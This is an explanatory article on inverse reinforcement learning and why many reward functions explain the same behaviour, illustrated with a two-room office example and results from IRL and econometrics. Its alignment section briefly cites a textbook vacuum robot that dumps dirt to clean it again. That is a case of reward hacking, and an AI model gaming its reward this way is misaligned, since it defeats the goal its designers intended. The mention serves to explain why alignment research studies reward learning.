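# Inferring a teacher's goals by watching: what inverse reinforcement learning can identify

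## Inferring what someone wants by watching what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of how it behaves. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a goal, written as a numerical score, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Computer scientists study IRL because many goals are hard to write down for a machine. Biologists face much the same problem when they ask why an animal forages as it does, as do economists when they ask how people would respond to a new tax.

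The difficulty appears in ordinary cases. Every working day, a woman leaves her desk to sit in the room next door. That room may be warmer or quieter, or have the telephone on which she expects a call. After a year, an onlooker can predict very well that she will go there again tomorrow, but knows hardly more about her reasons than after the first week. When the heating next door breaks down, she will stay at her desk if she was going there for the warmth, but keep going if it was for the quiet.

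In what follows the woman is the *teacher*, although she has no intention of teaching anything, and the onlooker is the *learner*.

### A world of two rooms

An *environment* consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It contains no goals. The office can be modeled as an environment with two states, room A and room B, and two actions, "stay" and "go". Staying always leaves the teacher where she is, and going always takes her to the other room.

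A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The woman's policy is to go whenever she is in A and stay whenever she is in B. A *reward function* R assigns each state-action pair a number representing how much the teacher wants it. Suppose she likes sitting in B and cares about nothing else, so R(B, stay) = 1 and the other three rewards are 0.

Because actions have later consequences, the teacher also needs a way to weigh the future against the present. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, does this: a reward that lies t steps ahead counts for γ to the power t of its face value. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected total of all discounted rewards from there on,

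V = R(now) + γ · R(next step) + γ² · R(the step after) + …

With γ = 0.9, staying in B forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the teacher starts in A, it gets 0 for moving to B and then the value of B discounted by one step, so starting in A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The last column below gives the value of taking an action once and then acting optimally.

| Room | Action | Leads to | Reward | Value of the action |
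|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 8.1 |
| A | go | B | 0 | 9 |
| B | stay | B | 1 | 10 |
| B | go | A | 0 | 8.1 |

Going is better in A and staying is better in B, so her policy is optimal for this reward. An environment, a reward function and a discount factor together make up a Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how IRL shares this framework with dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics. In IRL, the learner can't see the reward column of the table. It knows where each action leads and sees which actions the teacher takes, and it has to infer the rewards.

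### The problem and its two purposes

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem informally in 1998. The learner must determine the reward function that an agent is optimising. It has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) restated the problem for Markov decision processes and gave three algorithms. Two assume that the learner knows the teacher's whole policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed paths.

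Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. The first is to explain a natural system's behaviour by finding the reward it is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give the foraging of bees and the song of birds as examples. The second is apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill by working out an expert's goal and then pursuing it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example because a driver balances speed, safety and comfort in a way that is hard to put into a formula.

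Ng and Russell identified the main obstacle in the founding paper. Many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of these functions, because it makes every policy optimal. They proposed a rule of thumb that prefers rewards under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by a wide margin. This rule excludes the all-zero reward, but it adds no evidence about which candidate is true.

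### Why not simply copy the behaviour

A learner can copy a teacher without inferring the teacher's goals, by recording which action the teacher takes in each state and doing the same. This is called imitation learning or, in its simplest form, behavioural cloning. In the two rooms, the learner would copy the rule "go in A, stay in B", which would work perfectly.

A policy copied from a teacher tends to fail when the environment changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats Russell's argument that even a slight change, such as more noise in the effects of actions, will probably make a learned policy unusable, because nothing in the policy shows how to revise it. The teacher's goals stay the same, so a machine that has inferred the reward can work out a new policy for the new conditions. Economists infer preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars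 at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour gives almost no direct evidence of the effects of a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want from their choices under the high tax, then computed their choices under other rates. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

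The argument from transfer holds for the teacher's true reward, but a learner may recover a different one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the problem that several rewards fit one optimal policy, so the recovered reward may lead to different behavior than the true one once actions have new effects. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward learned in a single environment carries over only to environments that are similar enough in the relevant respects.

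The other reason to look for a goal is that an imitator is at best about as good as the person it copies. Joar Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025) illustrates this with chess. A program that imitates strong players may end up slightly better than any one of them by combining the best play of many. To invent new strategies and far surpass people, it has to aim at winning. The same would apply to a machine that helps the woman in the office. If she regularly takes a detour to the other room, an imitator takes it too, while a machine that has inferred her goal can find the shorter route. But it must first determine that the detour is a mistake and not something she enjoys, which requires assumptions about how the teacher errs.

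### Passive observation and identifiability

The learner considered here is passive. It watches the teacher but does not ask questions, choose the situations in which the teacher acts, or act itself. Russell calls for behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", but a passive learner sees only the circumstances that happen to arise. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an active learner selects the environments in which the expert gives demonstrations.

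More watching can remedy some of a passive learner's ignorance, but some may remain even with unlimited data. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind determine it, either exactly or up to a stated set of changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be everything that unlimited watching would show if the teacher's reward were R. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of watching can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The most the learner can hope to find is the class of rewards that share the same value of f as the teacher's reward.

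Whether watching identifies the reward well enough depends on what the reward is for. Let g(R) be what the learner wants to compute from the reward R, such as the best route to work. The data suffice if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g, because the remaining ambiguity then never changes the result.

### Three aims that need different amounts of knowledge

The easiest aim is to predict what the teacher will do in the environment where the learner watched it. Any reward in the class will do, since they all produce the same behaviour there. Rawat and Rust give a simple recipe for finding one. It assumes the common model of a *softmax-rational* teacher, which picks better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. The learner takes the logarithm of each action's probability and uses it as the reward. This reward reproduces the behaviour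 perfectly, but in general it differs from what the teacher wants.

Performing a task as well as the teacher in the same environment is not much harder. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward. This works because the algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance to other cars. If the learner's driving produces nearly the same average amount of every feature as the expert's, it scores nearly the same whatever the weights are. In the largest published application of IRL, Google Maps fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report that its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Recommending good routes on roads where people already drive does not require the true reward either.

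Acting for the teacher somewhere else requires more, as the two rooms show. Suppose a second reward function rewards arriving in B but not sitting there. It gives 9 for going from A to B, −10 for going from B to A, and 0 for staying in either room. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is still to go from A to B and stay there, so in these rooms the "arriving" reward predicts the teacher's actions as well as the "sitting" reward in the table.

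Now suppose that builders alter room A. The door jams, so "go" leads nowhere, and a moving floor carries anyone who stands still into B. A helper with the sitting reward stands still, rides into B and remains there. A helper with the arriving reward keeps pushing at the jammed door forever, collecting 9 for each push, worth 90 in all. It even leaves B if it starts there, because −10 + 0.9 × 90 = 71 is more than the 0 it gets for staying. If the teacher's true reward is the sitting reward, this helper achieves nothing for her. The example depends on attaching the reward to the attempt instead of the arrival, but a learner that has only seen the attempt succeed cannot tell which of the two is rewarded. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures failures of this kind by how much performance a given use can lose when the learner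 picks the wrong member of the class.

Learning the reward itself is the most demanding aim. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that someone who uses IRL for imitation need not care whether the inferred preferences are real, but someone who wants to understand an agent's motives needs them to be as accurate as possible. Even a learner who could predict an optimal teacher in every environment could not fully determine the teacher's reward. Doubling all rewards leaves the best actions the same in every environment, so an optimal teacher's choices do not show how strong its preferences are overall. Anyone who wants to weigh one person's gain against another's loss has to get that scale from some other source.

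### Why the question matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers in the field took up IRL because it is easy to write down the wrong goal. In Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. If people cannot write down what they want, a machine might still infer it from what they do. Skalse adds that people produce behaviour all the time without anyone having to label it, so IRL has far more data to draw on than methods that rely on human ratings. Skalse would give up on IRL if small errors in the assumed link between wants and behaviour turned out to cause large errors in the inferred reward.

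The strongest version of the idea is *ambitious value learning*. Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines it as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour. This function scores whole courses of events and captures what humans care about, so that an AI system can maximise it and do better for people than they could do for themselves. (Narrow value learning covers only what a person wants within a particular task or domain.) Because the system must go beyond anything its teachers have done, ambitious value learning requires at least the second of the three aims, in environments very unlike those where the teachers were observed. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data for the sake of argument. The data could even include how people react in arbitrary simulated surroundings with false memories of their lives, which is much more than a passive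 observer would see.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that someone who had lived a different life would be a different person with different values, so such experiments would not converge on one consistent function. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now and varying only what happens next. This answers the objection about the past, but Shah agreed that a person's later values may still depend on which arguments they hear first.

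Outsiders have sometimes assumed that ambitious value learning is the field's working plan. In 2019 Michael Cohen wrote, as a criticism, that IRL as people usually describe it feels nearly complete, as if it lacked only a stronger learning algorithm and a way to pick out human actions in a video. Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, objected that researchers there did not expect running IRL to yield the one true utility function and were not even investigating that plan. Another participant cited a recent article by Russell, in which machines "invert" human behaviour to learn the preferences behind it, and asked whether this was the same plan. Shah admitted that it sounded like it but doubted that Russell intended it, because in Russell's proposal the machine remains uncertain about what people want and acts accordingly.

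Cohen then remarked that where several rewards fit the behaviour equally well, a learner will never become certain of the utility function, however long it watches. Shah agreed, and asked why anyone would need that certainty if they were certain about the policy. Someone who knows the right action in every environment the machine will ever meet doesn't need a utility function, but someone who knows only what the teacher did before the builders came still needs one.

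## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

A learner that only watches a teacher cannot determine the teacher's reward, even with all the information that passive observation could provide. This is true even if it knows the environment, the discount factor, the exact probability that the teacher takes each action in each state, and how the teacher chooses actions based on its reward. The range of rewards that remain possible depends on whether the teacher makes mistakes.

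### A teacher that never makes mistakes

Doubling all rewards does not change what an optimal teacher does, and a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, fits any behaviour.

A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Pick any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state s. Pay the teacher a bonus for each state it reaches and make it repay the bonus on leaving:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

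Here s′ is the state in which the action ends. The teacher's reward increases by γΦ(s′) when it reaches s′ and decreases by Φ(s′) one step later. Discounting multiplies the later decrease by γ, so the two changes cancel. Along any path, only the first decrease, Φ of the starting state, remains. It lowers every policy's total discounted reward by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

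The "sitting" and "arriving" rewards for the woman in the office differ in just this way. The sitting reward gives 1 for each step spent in B, and setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 turns it into the arriving reward. Going from A to B then gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, staying in B gives 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and leaving B gives −10.

Skalse and Abate describe every reward that fits an optimal teacher. Each state is assigned any number ψ(s). Each optimal action then earns ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s′)], where E is the average over the states the action may lead to. Every other action earns any amount less than the value of the same expression for that action. For instance, if ψ = 0 in both rooms, going from A to B and staying in B both earn 0, while staying in A and going back there may each earn −1 or −1,000. The learner cannot tell whether the woman mildly prefers B or dreads A, because her behaviour reveals only inequalities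 between the four rewards, and each reward can vary within them.

This description assumes that the learner sees every optimal action. A teacher with two equally good actions may always take the same one out of habit. A learner that allows for such habits cannot rule out the constant reward, and a machine that maximises a constant reward may do anything.

### A teacher that sometimes makes mistakes

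A teacher's mistakes help the learner infer its goals. An optimal teacher reveals only which action is best, but a softmax-rational teacher also reveals how much better that action is than the others, because it makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with such a teacher's policy.

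Their teacher maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness. At each step the bonus is λ times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. A large λ makes the choices nearly uniform, and as λ shrinks to 0 the teacher becomes optimal. Let V(s) be the value of state s to this teacher, future bonuses included, and let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] be the value of taking action a there. The best compromise between value and randomness is then

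π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ), where V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

and the sum runs over all actions. Subtracting V(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), or

**r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]**

The learner knows everything on the right except V. Every reward that produces the policy π must have this form for some V. We still need to check whether every V gives a reward that produces π.

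It rules out none. Take any function V and compute r from the formula. The value of action a in state s, computed with this V, is then λ log π(a|s) + V(s). Putting that into the equation for the value gives

λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(V(s) / λ) = V(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So the chosen V solves the equation that defines the teacher's value function. As γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution. A teacher with reward r therefore really does value the states according to V, and its policy is π.

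The reward class of a softmax-rational teacher thus contains one reward for each function V. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the last probability in each state follows from the others, so n remain free. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, the learner can determine 300 of the 400 dimensions. One of the 100 free dimensions corresponds to raising V by the same amount everywhere, which only adds a constant to all rewards and never affects behaviour, but the other 99 can matter.

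The two terms in V are potential shaping with Φ = −V, so shaping is the only ambiguity left. Rescaling is no longer an ambiguity because it changes behaviour. Suppose the woman's rewards equal the logarithms of her action probabilities, and she goes from A to B with probability 0.8. Doubling those rewards raises the probability to 0.94. We can rule out rescaling this way only if we know λ. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that the scale of the reward and λ can't be identified separately from behaviour, and they follow the usual practice of setting λ to 1.

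The name "softmax-rational" covers two slightly different teachers. The teacher in Cao and colleagues' model takes into account that its future actions will be partly random and places value on that randomness, while Skalse and Abate's Boltzmann-rational teacher values each action as if it would act perfectly after that. Skalse and Abate prove that both teachers leave the same ambiguity about the reward. In the two-room example below, the rewards and choice probabilities are the same for both, but the action values are for Cao and colleagues' teacher.

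Some facts about the reward hold for every reward in the class. Suppose room B has two chairs, and sitting in either one keeps the woman in B. If she takes the left chair three times as often as the right one, then with λ = 1 her reward for sitting in the left chair is higher by log 3 ≈ 1.10, for any V. When two actions lead to different states, the policy determines only the difference in their total value. As Cao and colleagues explain, that total combines the immediate reward with the teacher's preferences about the resulting state.

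### Two rewards for one policy

Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The woman now makes mistakes. She goes with probability 0.8 in A and stays with probability 0.8 in B. The table shows the formula's results, first with V = 0 in both rooms, then with V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 10.

| Room | Action | Probability | First reward (V = 0) | Value of the action | Second reward (V(B) = 10) | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
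| A | go | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −9.22 | −0.22 |
| A | stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| B | stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.78 | 9.78 |
| B | go | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 8.39 | 8.39 |

For example, the second reward for going from A is log 0.8 + 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9.22. Adding B's discounted value of 9 gives the action a total value of −0.22.

Both rewards yield the same policy. In A, each action has the same value under both rewards, and the exponentials give probabilities of exp(−0.22) = 0.8 and exp(−1.61) = 0.2. In B, the second reward raises both values by 10, which multiplies both exponentials by the same factor, so the odds of staying remain four to one.

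The first reward is the logarithm of the policy, as in Rawat and Rust. Under it both rooms are equally valuable, so only the immediate reward of each action affects the woman's choice. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume the teacher is short-sighted in this way, because they take the probability of a path to grow exponentially with its total reward.

The second reward adds something like a bank deposit. The woman pays 9 to enter B, collects 1 in interest for each step she stays, and gets 10 back when she leaves. At a discount factor of 0.9, she breaks even on the deposit, so it doesn't change what she does. But the second reward implies very different motives. She would hate going to B, and the most rewarding thing she could do there would be to leave.

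### Locking the door

Now someone locks the door, so "go" no longer moves the woman out of either room. In A, both actions leave her in A with the same future, so only their immediate rewards determine which is better.

Under the first reward she still tries the door with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. Under the second, exp(−9.22) is about 0.0001 and exp(−1.61) is 0.2, so she tries it with probability 0.0005. In B the second reward has the opposite effect. She used the door 20% of the time when it was open, but now she tries it 99.95% of the time because each attempt brings 8.39.

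Other choices of V give different predictions. If V(A) = 0 and V(B) = d, the log-odds that she tries the locked door from A are 1.39 − 0.9d. Since d can be any number, the predicted probability can be anything between 0 and 1. So knowing exactly how she behaves when the door is open doesn't narrow down how she will behave when it is locked.

This is consistent with a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. According to Skalse and Abate, it states that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. The theorem applies when the shaping term depends on the state the teacher actually reaches. If the woman loses the 9 only on arriving in B, she loses nothing at a locked door and tries it with probability 0.8, just as under the first reward. The formula for r(s, a) instead subtracts the 9 whenever she chooses "go", because with the door open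 that choice always takes her to B.

Skalse and Abate treat uncertainty about where an action leads as a separate source of ambiguity. Rewards can shift between an action's possible outcomes without changing behaviour, as long as the expected reward stays the same. If an outcome never happens, its reward can take any value. Before the door was locked, staying in A after choosing "go" was one such outcome.

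### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless for a use if every reward in the class leads to the same result. Skalse and Abate apply this test to kinds of data as well as to uses, and prove that anything a learner computes from the data alone is at least as ambiguous as the data.

Softmax-rational behaviour passes this test for all the usual purposes in the environment where the learner watched it. It determines how all policies rank there, including which are best. Suppose the woman is in B, and the learner compares staying there for good with moving to A for good. Counting only the discounted rewards, the totals are −2.23 and −16.09 under the first reward, and 7.77 and −6.09 under the second. Staying is better by 13.86 under both. Van der Laan and colleagues use this fact to estimate how much better one policy is than another without finding the reward itself, using the logarithm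 of the policy in its place.

Optimal behaviour identifies only the best policies. It does not generally determine how the others rank, except in an environment with one state and two actions. If the woman has never made a mistake and a blocked corridor closes her usual route, the learner cannot tell which of two detours she would prefer.

The guarantees do not hold when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they disagree as much as possible. They prove that if the transition probabilities differ from those in the observed environment in even one state, every reward class contains rewards whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem holds for optimal teachers and for both kinds of softmax-rational teachers.

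The two rooms show how a tiny change can have such a surprisingly large effect. Suppose V(B) is 10,000 instead of 10, so that choosing "go" in A carries a penalty of about 9,000. While the door works perfectly, the huge penalties and rewards cancel exactly. Now suppose the door sticks once in a hundred attempts, on the A side only. Under the first reward, the woman still goes with probability 0.8. Under the new one, she practically never goes, because each attempt carries an expected loss of about 90 from the times when she takes the penalty but doesn't get in.

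Changing the discount factor has a similar effect, and tying the added rewards to arrivals does not prevent it. Suppose the deposit is added to the sitting reward, so that entering B gives −9, each step there gives 2, and leaving gives 10. With γ = 0.9, an optimal teacher goes to B and stays. With γ = 0.7, it remains in A, because its best option after entering B is to leave at once for 10, which is worth only 7 at the time of entry. Under the sitting reward alone, it would still go to B.

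These theorems describe the worst member of the class of rewards that explain the behaviour. A learner that prefers small rewards would never choose V(B) = 10,000 and might predict well after a small change. But that preference would come from its designers, since the behaviour supports every reward in the class equally. Observing the teacher in more environments can narrow the class, and unknown biases in the teacher widen it.

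### Situations that the teacher never reaches

So far the learner has known the teacher's policy in every state. But a record of behaviour reveals the policy only in the states the teacher visits. Suppose the office has a third room, C, which nobody can enter from A or B. The record would be the same whatever the woman would do or enjoy in C.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for softmax-rational teachers that act for a limited number of steps. The teacher's paths determine its policy except in situations that occur with probability zero, and they do not determine the rewards in those situations either. They also prove that all such teachers can reach the same situations, whatever their goals, because each takes every action with some positive probability, so the only situations a teacher never reaches are those that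 no behaviour could reach.

An optimal teacher leaves many more states unvisited. If the woman starts in B and never errs, she never enters A, so the learner can't tell what she would do there. Her behaviour shows only that leaving B would not earn her more reward than staying. Skalse and Abate assume that every state is reachable and suggest deleting unreachable states from the model. This doesn't affect predictions in the same office, but once builders open a way into C, the rewards there become relevant to predicting her behaviour.

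Even where every state is reachable, the teacher may visit some too rarely for them to appear in real data. With λ = 1, a teacher takes an action worth 20 less than the best one about once in 500 million choices. A learner with unlimited data would see this happen, but one with a realistic amount probably would not.

More data does help the learner estimate the part of the reward that affects behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed paths. They measure each error by its effect on behaviour, so an error with no effect would count as zero, but they assume that every error has some effect. Without that assumption, the analysis applies to classes of weights that produce the same behaviour. The learner then finds the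 right class quickly, but more data never helps it choose within that class.

### The same limit in econometrics

Economists reached this limit earlier, in *dynamic discrete choice*, the study of repeated decisions between a few options. In their model the teacher makes no mistakes. At every step, each action has a reward that the researcher wants to estimate, plus a random extra that only the teacher can see, and the teacher picks the best action given both. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the extras follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with mean zero and the right spread, this teacher behaves exactly like the softmax-rational teacher with λ = 1, so no record of states and actions can distinguish the two. The learner therefore cannot tell whether the woman strays from B by mistake or for good reasons that it cannot see.

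Two rewards produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Cao and colleagues stated it for IRL in 2021.

Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state, called the *anchor action*. Kang's example is the decision of when to replace a bus engine, which John Rust modelled in 1987. If the researcher knows what a new engine costs, replacing the engine can serve as the anchor. With one reward known in every state, the formula gives one equation for each unknown V(s), and these equations have exactly one solution. Researchers can instead assume that the reward depends only on the state. This determines the reward up to a constant if the actions move the teacher between states in sufficiently varied ways, as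 they do in the two rooms.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, since a suitable reward exists whatever the teacher's behaviour. That is true in the watched environment. But the choice of anchor affects predictions elsewhere, as the woman's policy of 0.8 and 0.2 shows when the learner interprets it under three different assumptions:

| Assumption | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, go | Probability of trying the locked door from A |
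|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying is worth 0 in both rooms | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 | 0.999999 |
| Going is worth 0 in both rooms | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Only the room matters, and A is worth 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.50 |

The learner concludes that the woman loves going to B if staying is the anchor, and that she likes being there if going is the anchor. All three rewards fit her behaviour perfectly while the door is open, so choosing between them requires other information. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field, which can, for example, make it reasonable to give an outside option a reward of zero. A bus company can look up the price of an engine, but the learner in the office would have to know independently what at least one of the woman's actions in each room is worth to her.

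## What watching in different environments adds

While the door is open, the woman's behaviour does not show how much more she values being in room B than in room A. Watching her with the door locked fills that gap, because her log-odds of trying it from A are then

r(A, go) − r(A, stay) = log 4 − 0.9 (V(B) − V(A))

Log 4 is her log-odds of going when the door is open. If she tries the locked door half the time, the left side is 0 and V(B) − V(A) is 1.39 / 0.9 = 1.54. Of the three anchoring assumptions that fitted her earlier behaviour equally well, only one also fits this behaviour, namely that she likes being in B and gets nothing from the act of going there. If she had kept trying the door 80% of the time, the learner would have concluded that she values the moves themselves. The learner still can't tell whether a constant has been added to all four rewards.

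Observing the woman in room B tests whether a single reward can explain her behavior. The log-odds of trying the locked door from B are the negative of those from A, so if she tries it half the time from A, she must also try it half the time from B. If she doesn't, no single reward explains everything the learner has seen. Her wishes may have changed, or she may not have noticed the lock.

### Two environments or two discount factors

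Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A softmax-rational teacher acts in two environments with the same states, actions and reward. Each environment gives the learner a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value function. Since the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

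With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues call the environments *value-distinguishing* if the equations without the two logarithms hold only when V₁ or V₂ is constant. In that case, at most one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant.

The transition probabilities may even be the same if the discount factors differ. Suppose the door is open and the woman's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If she likes being in B, her probability of going there falls from 0.8 to 0.68, because the time she will spend there counts for less. If she values the moves themselves, it stays at 0.8. A passive learner might see such a change when her job becomes insecure, since a fixed chance that the job ends at each step works like a lower discount factor.

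A deadline can also help. As it approaches, the teacher has less future to consider, so its policy changes while its reward stays the same. On the last step, the woman reveals the same thing she would at a locked door, provided the learner knows what finishing in each room is worth to her. Cao and colleagues work out when a single environment with a deadline determines the reward up to a constant. If each action has only one possible outcome and the teacher can stay in its starting state, the deadline only has to allow at least one more step than the journey to the farthest state takes, so two steps are enough in the two rooms.

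It is hard to tell from the definition whether two environments are value-distinguishing. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent test that a computer can run. The test builds a matrix by placing I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side for each action, where T₁ and T₂ are the matrices of that action's transition probabilities in the two environments, and then stacking the blocks for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, one less than the number of unknown values. For the office with the door open and then locked, the rank is 3, as required. When only the discount factor changes, there is a simpler test, which is also the condition under which behaviour in a single environment identifies a reward that depends only on the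 state.

Environments that differ at random usually pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random examples with 18 states and five actions, all of which had the required rank of 35. A 10-by-10 grid also passed when the agent's moves were 40% random in one environment and 20% random in the other.

Passing the test guarantees success only with unlimited data. Suppose the door merely sticks once in a hundred attempts on both sides. The rank is still 3, but a woman who likes being in B now goes there with probability 0.7998, and one who values the moves themselves goes there with probability 0.8. Telling them apart would take more than ten million observed choices, whereas the locked door required only a few dozen. Cao and colleagues therefore stress that the equations should be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policy cause only small errors in the reward.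 The learner may also have the transition probabilities slightly wrong, and a tiny error can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues prove that the test result still holds if the matrix passes by a wide enough margin relative to that error.

### How many environments an optimal teacher requires

An optimal teacher's behaviour gives the learner only inequalities on the reward, not the equations that a softmax-rational teacher's behaviour gives, so the learner has to watch an optimal teacher in more environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case for rewards that depend only on the state. They separate two causes of ambiguity. *Representational* unidentifiability covers changes of scale, added constants and the constant reward that fits any behaviour. No observation removes it, and Amin and Singh consider it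 superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. *Experimental* unidentifiability covers rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the watched environments but different behaviour elsewhere.

Amin and Singh show that a learner who can design environments freely can reduce the experimental part as far as it likes. The learner first pairs up the states and lets the teacher choose which state in each pair to remain in. One environment can include all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar procedure finds the worst state. In every other state, the teacher then chooses between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The learner adjusts α from round to round to find the value at which the teacher switches, which shows where the state lies between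 worst and best. For d states and an error of at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε). With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 are enough.

Nobody can rebuild a person's surroundings like this, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner that can only choose from a given set of environments. In their example, an agent walks through a maze to a square x and passes a square y on the way. It may care only about x, or it may also like y a little. Moving the walls so that y is no longer on the route shows which. Another maze shows that the agent prefers y once x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, which indicates roughly how much it likes each.

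They tested this on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had a reward of 0. The table shows the largest error in any square's estimated reward.

| What the learner watches | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One maze, with the best of many settings | more than 5 |
| 25 randomly generated mazes | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many rewards as possible | 0.27 |

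With random mazes, the error seemed to stop falling, probably because new mazes mostly repeated what earlier ones had shown. A passive learner's situation is more like the middle row than the last, and few people's surroundings vary as much as random mazes do.

### Preferences that no variation reveals

Some parts of a reward remain hidden no matter how many environments the learner watches. Suppose the learner also records whether the sun is shining outside the office. Adding 5 to all of the woman's rewards on sunny days would not change what she does in any office, because her actions don't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove this for every *exogenous* variable, meaning one whose next value depends only on its present value and not on the teacher's actions. If the state includes such a variable, the learner cannot identify the reward up to a constant, however many teachers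 it watches. They note that such variables are common in economics, including customer demand and stock prices.

This ambiguity does no harm if the learner can't change the variable either. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward inferred from two environments leads to the optimal policy in a third if and only if watching the teacher in the third would not narrow the reward class further. This condition depends only on transition probabilities and discount factors, so a learner can check it before anyone has acted in the new environment.

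In one of their experiments, wind from one of four directions pushes an agent around a grid. The reward was never fully identifiable. Adding environments with different mixes of winds narrowed the class of possible rewards until there were four environments, after which more made no difference. The inferred reward still produced the optimal policy for a mix of winds the learner had not seen. In another experiment, they modelled a firm deciding how much to invest and observed it under two levels of random variation in productivity, 0.02 and 0.04. The matrix had rank 552, below the required 799, but the reward class correctly predicted the firm's behaviour at a level of 0.6.

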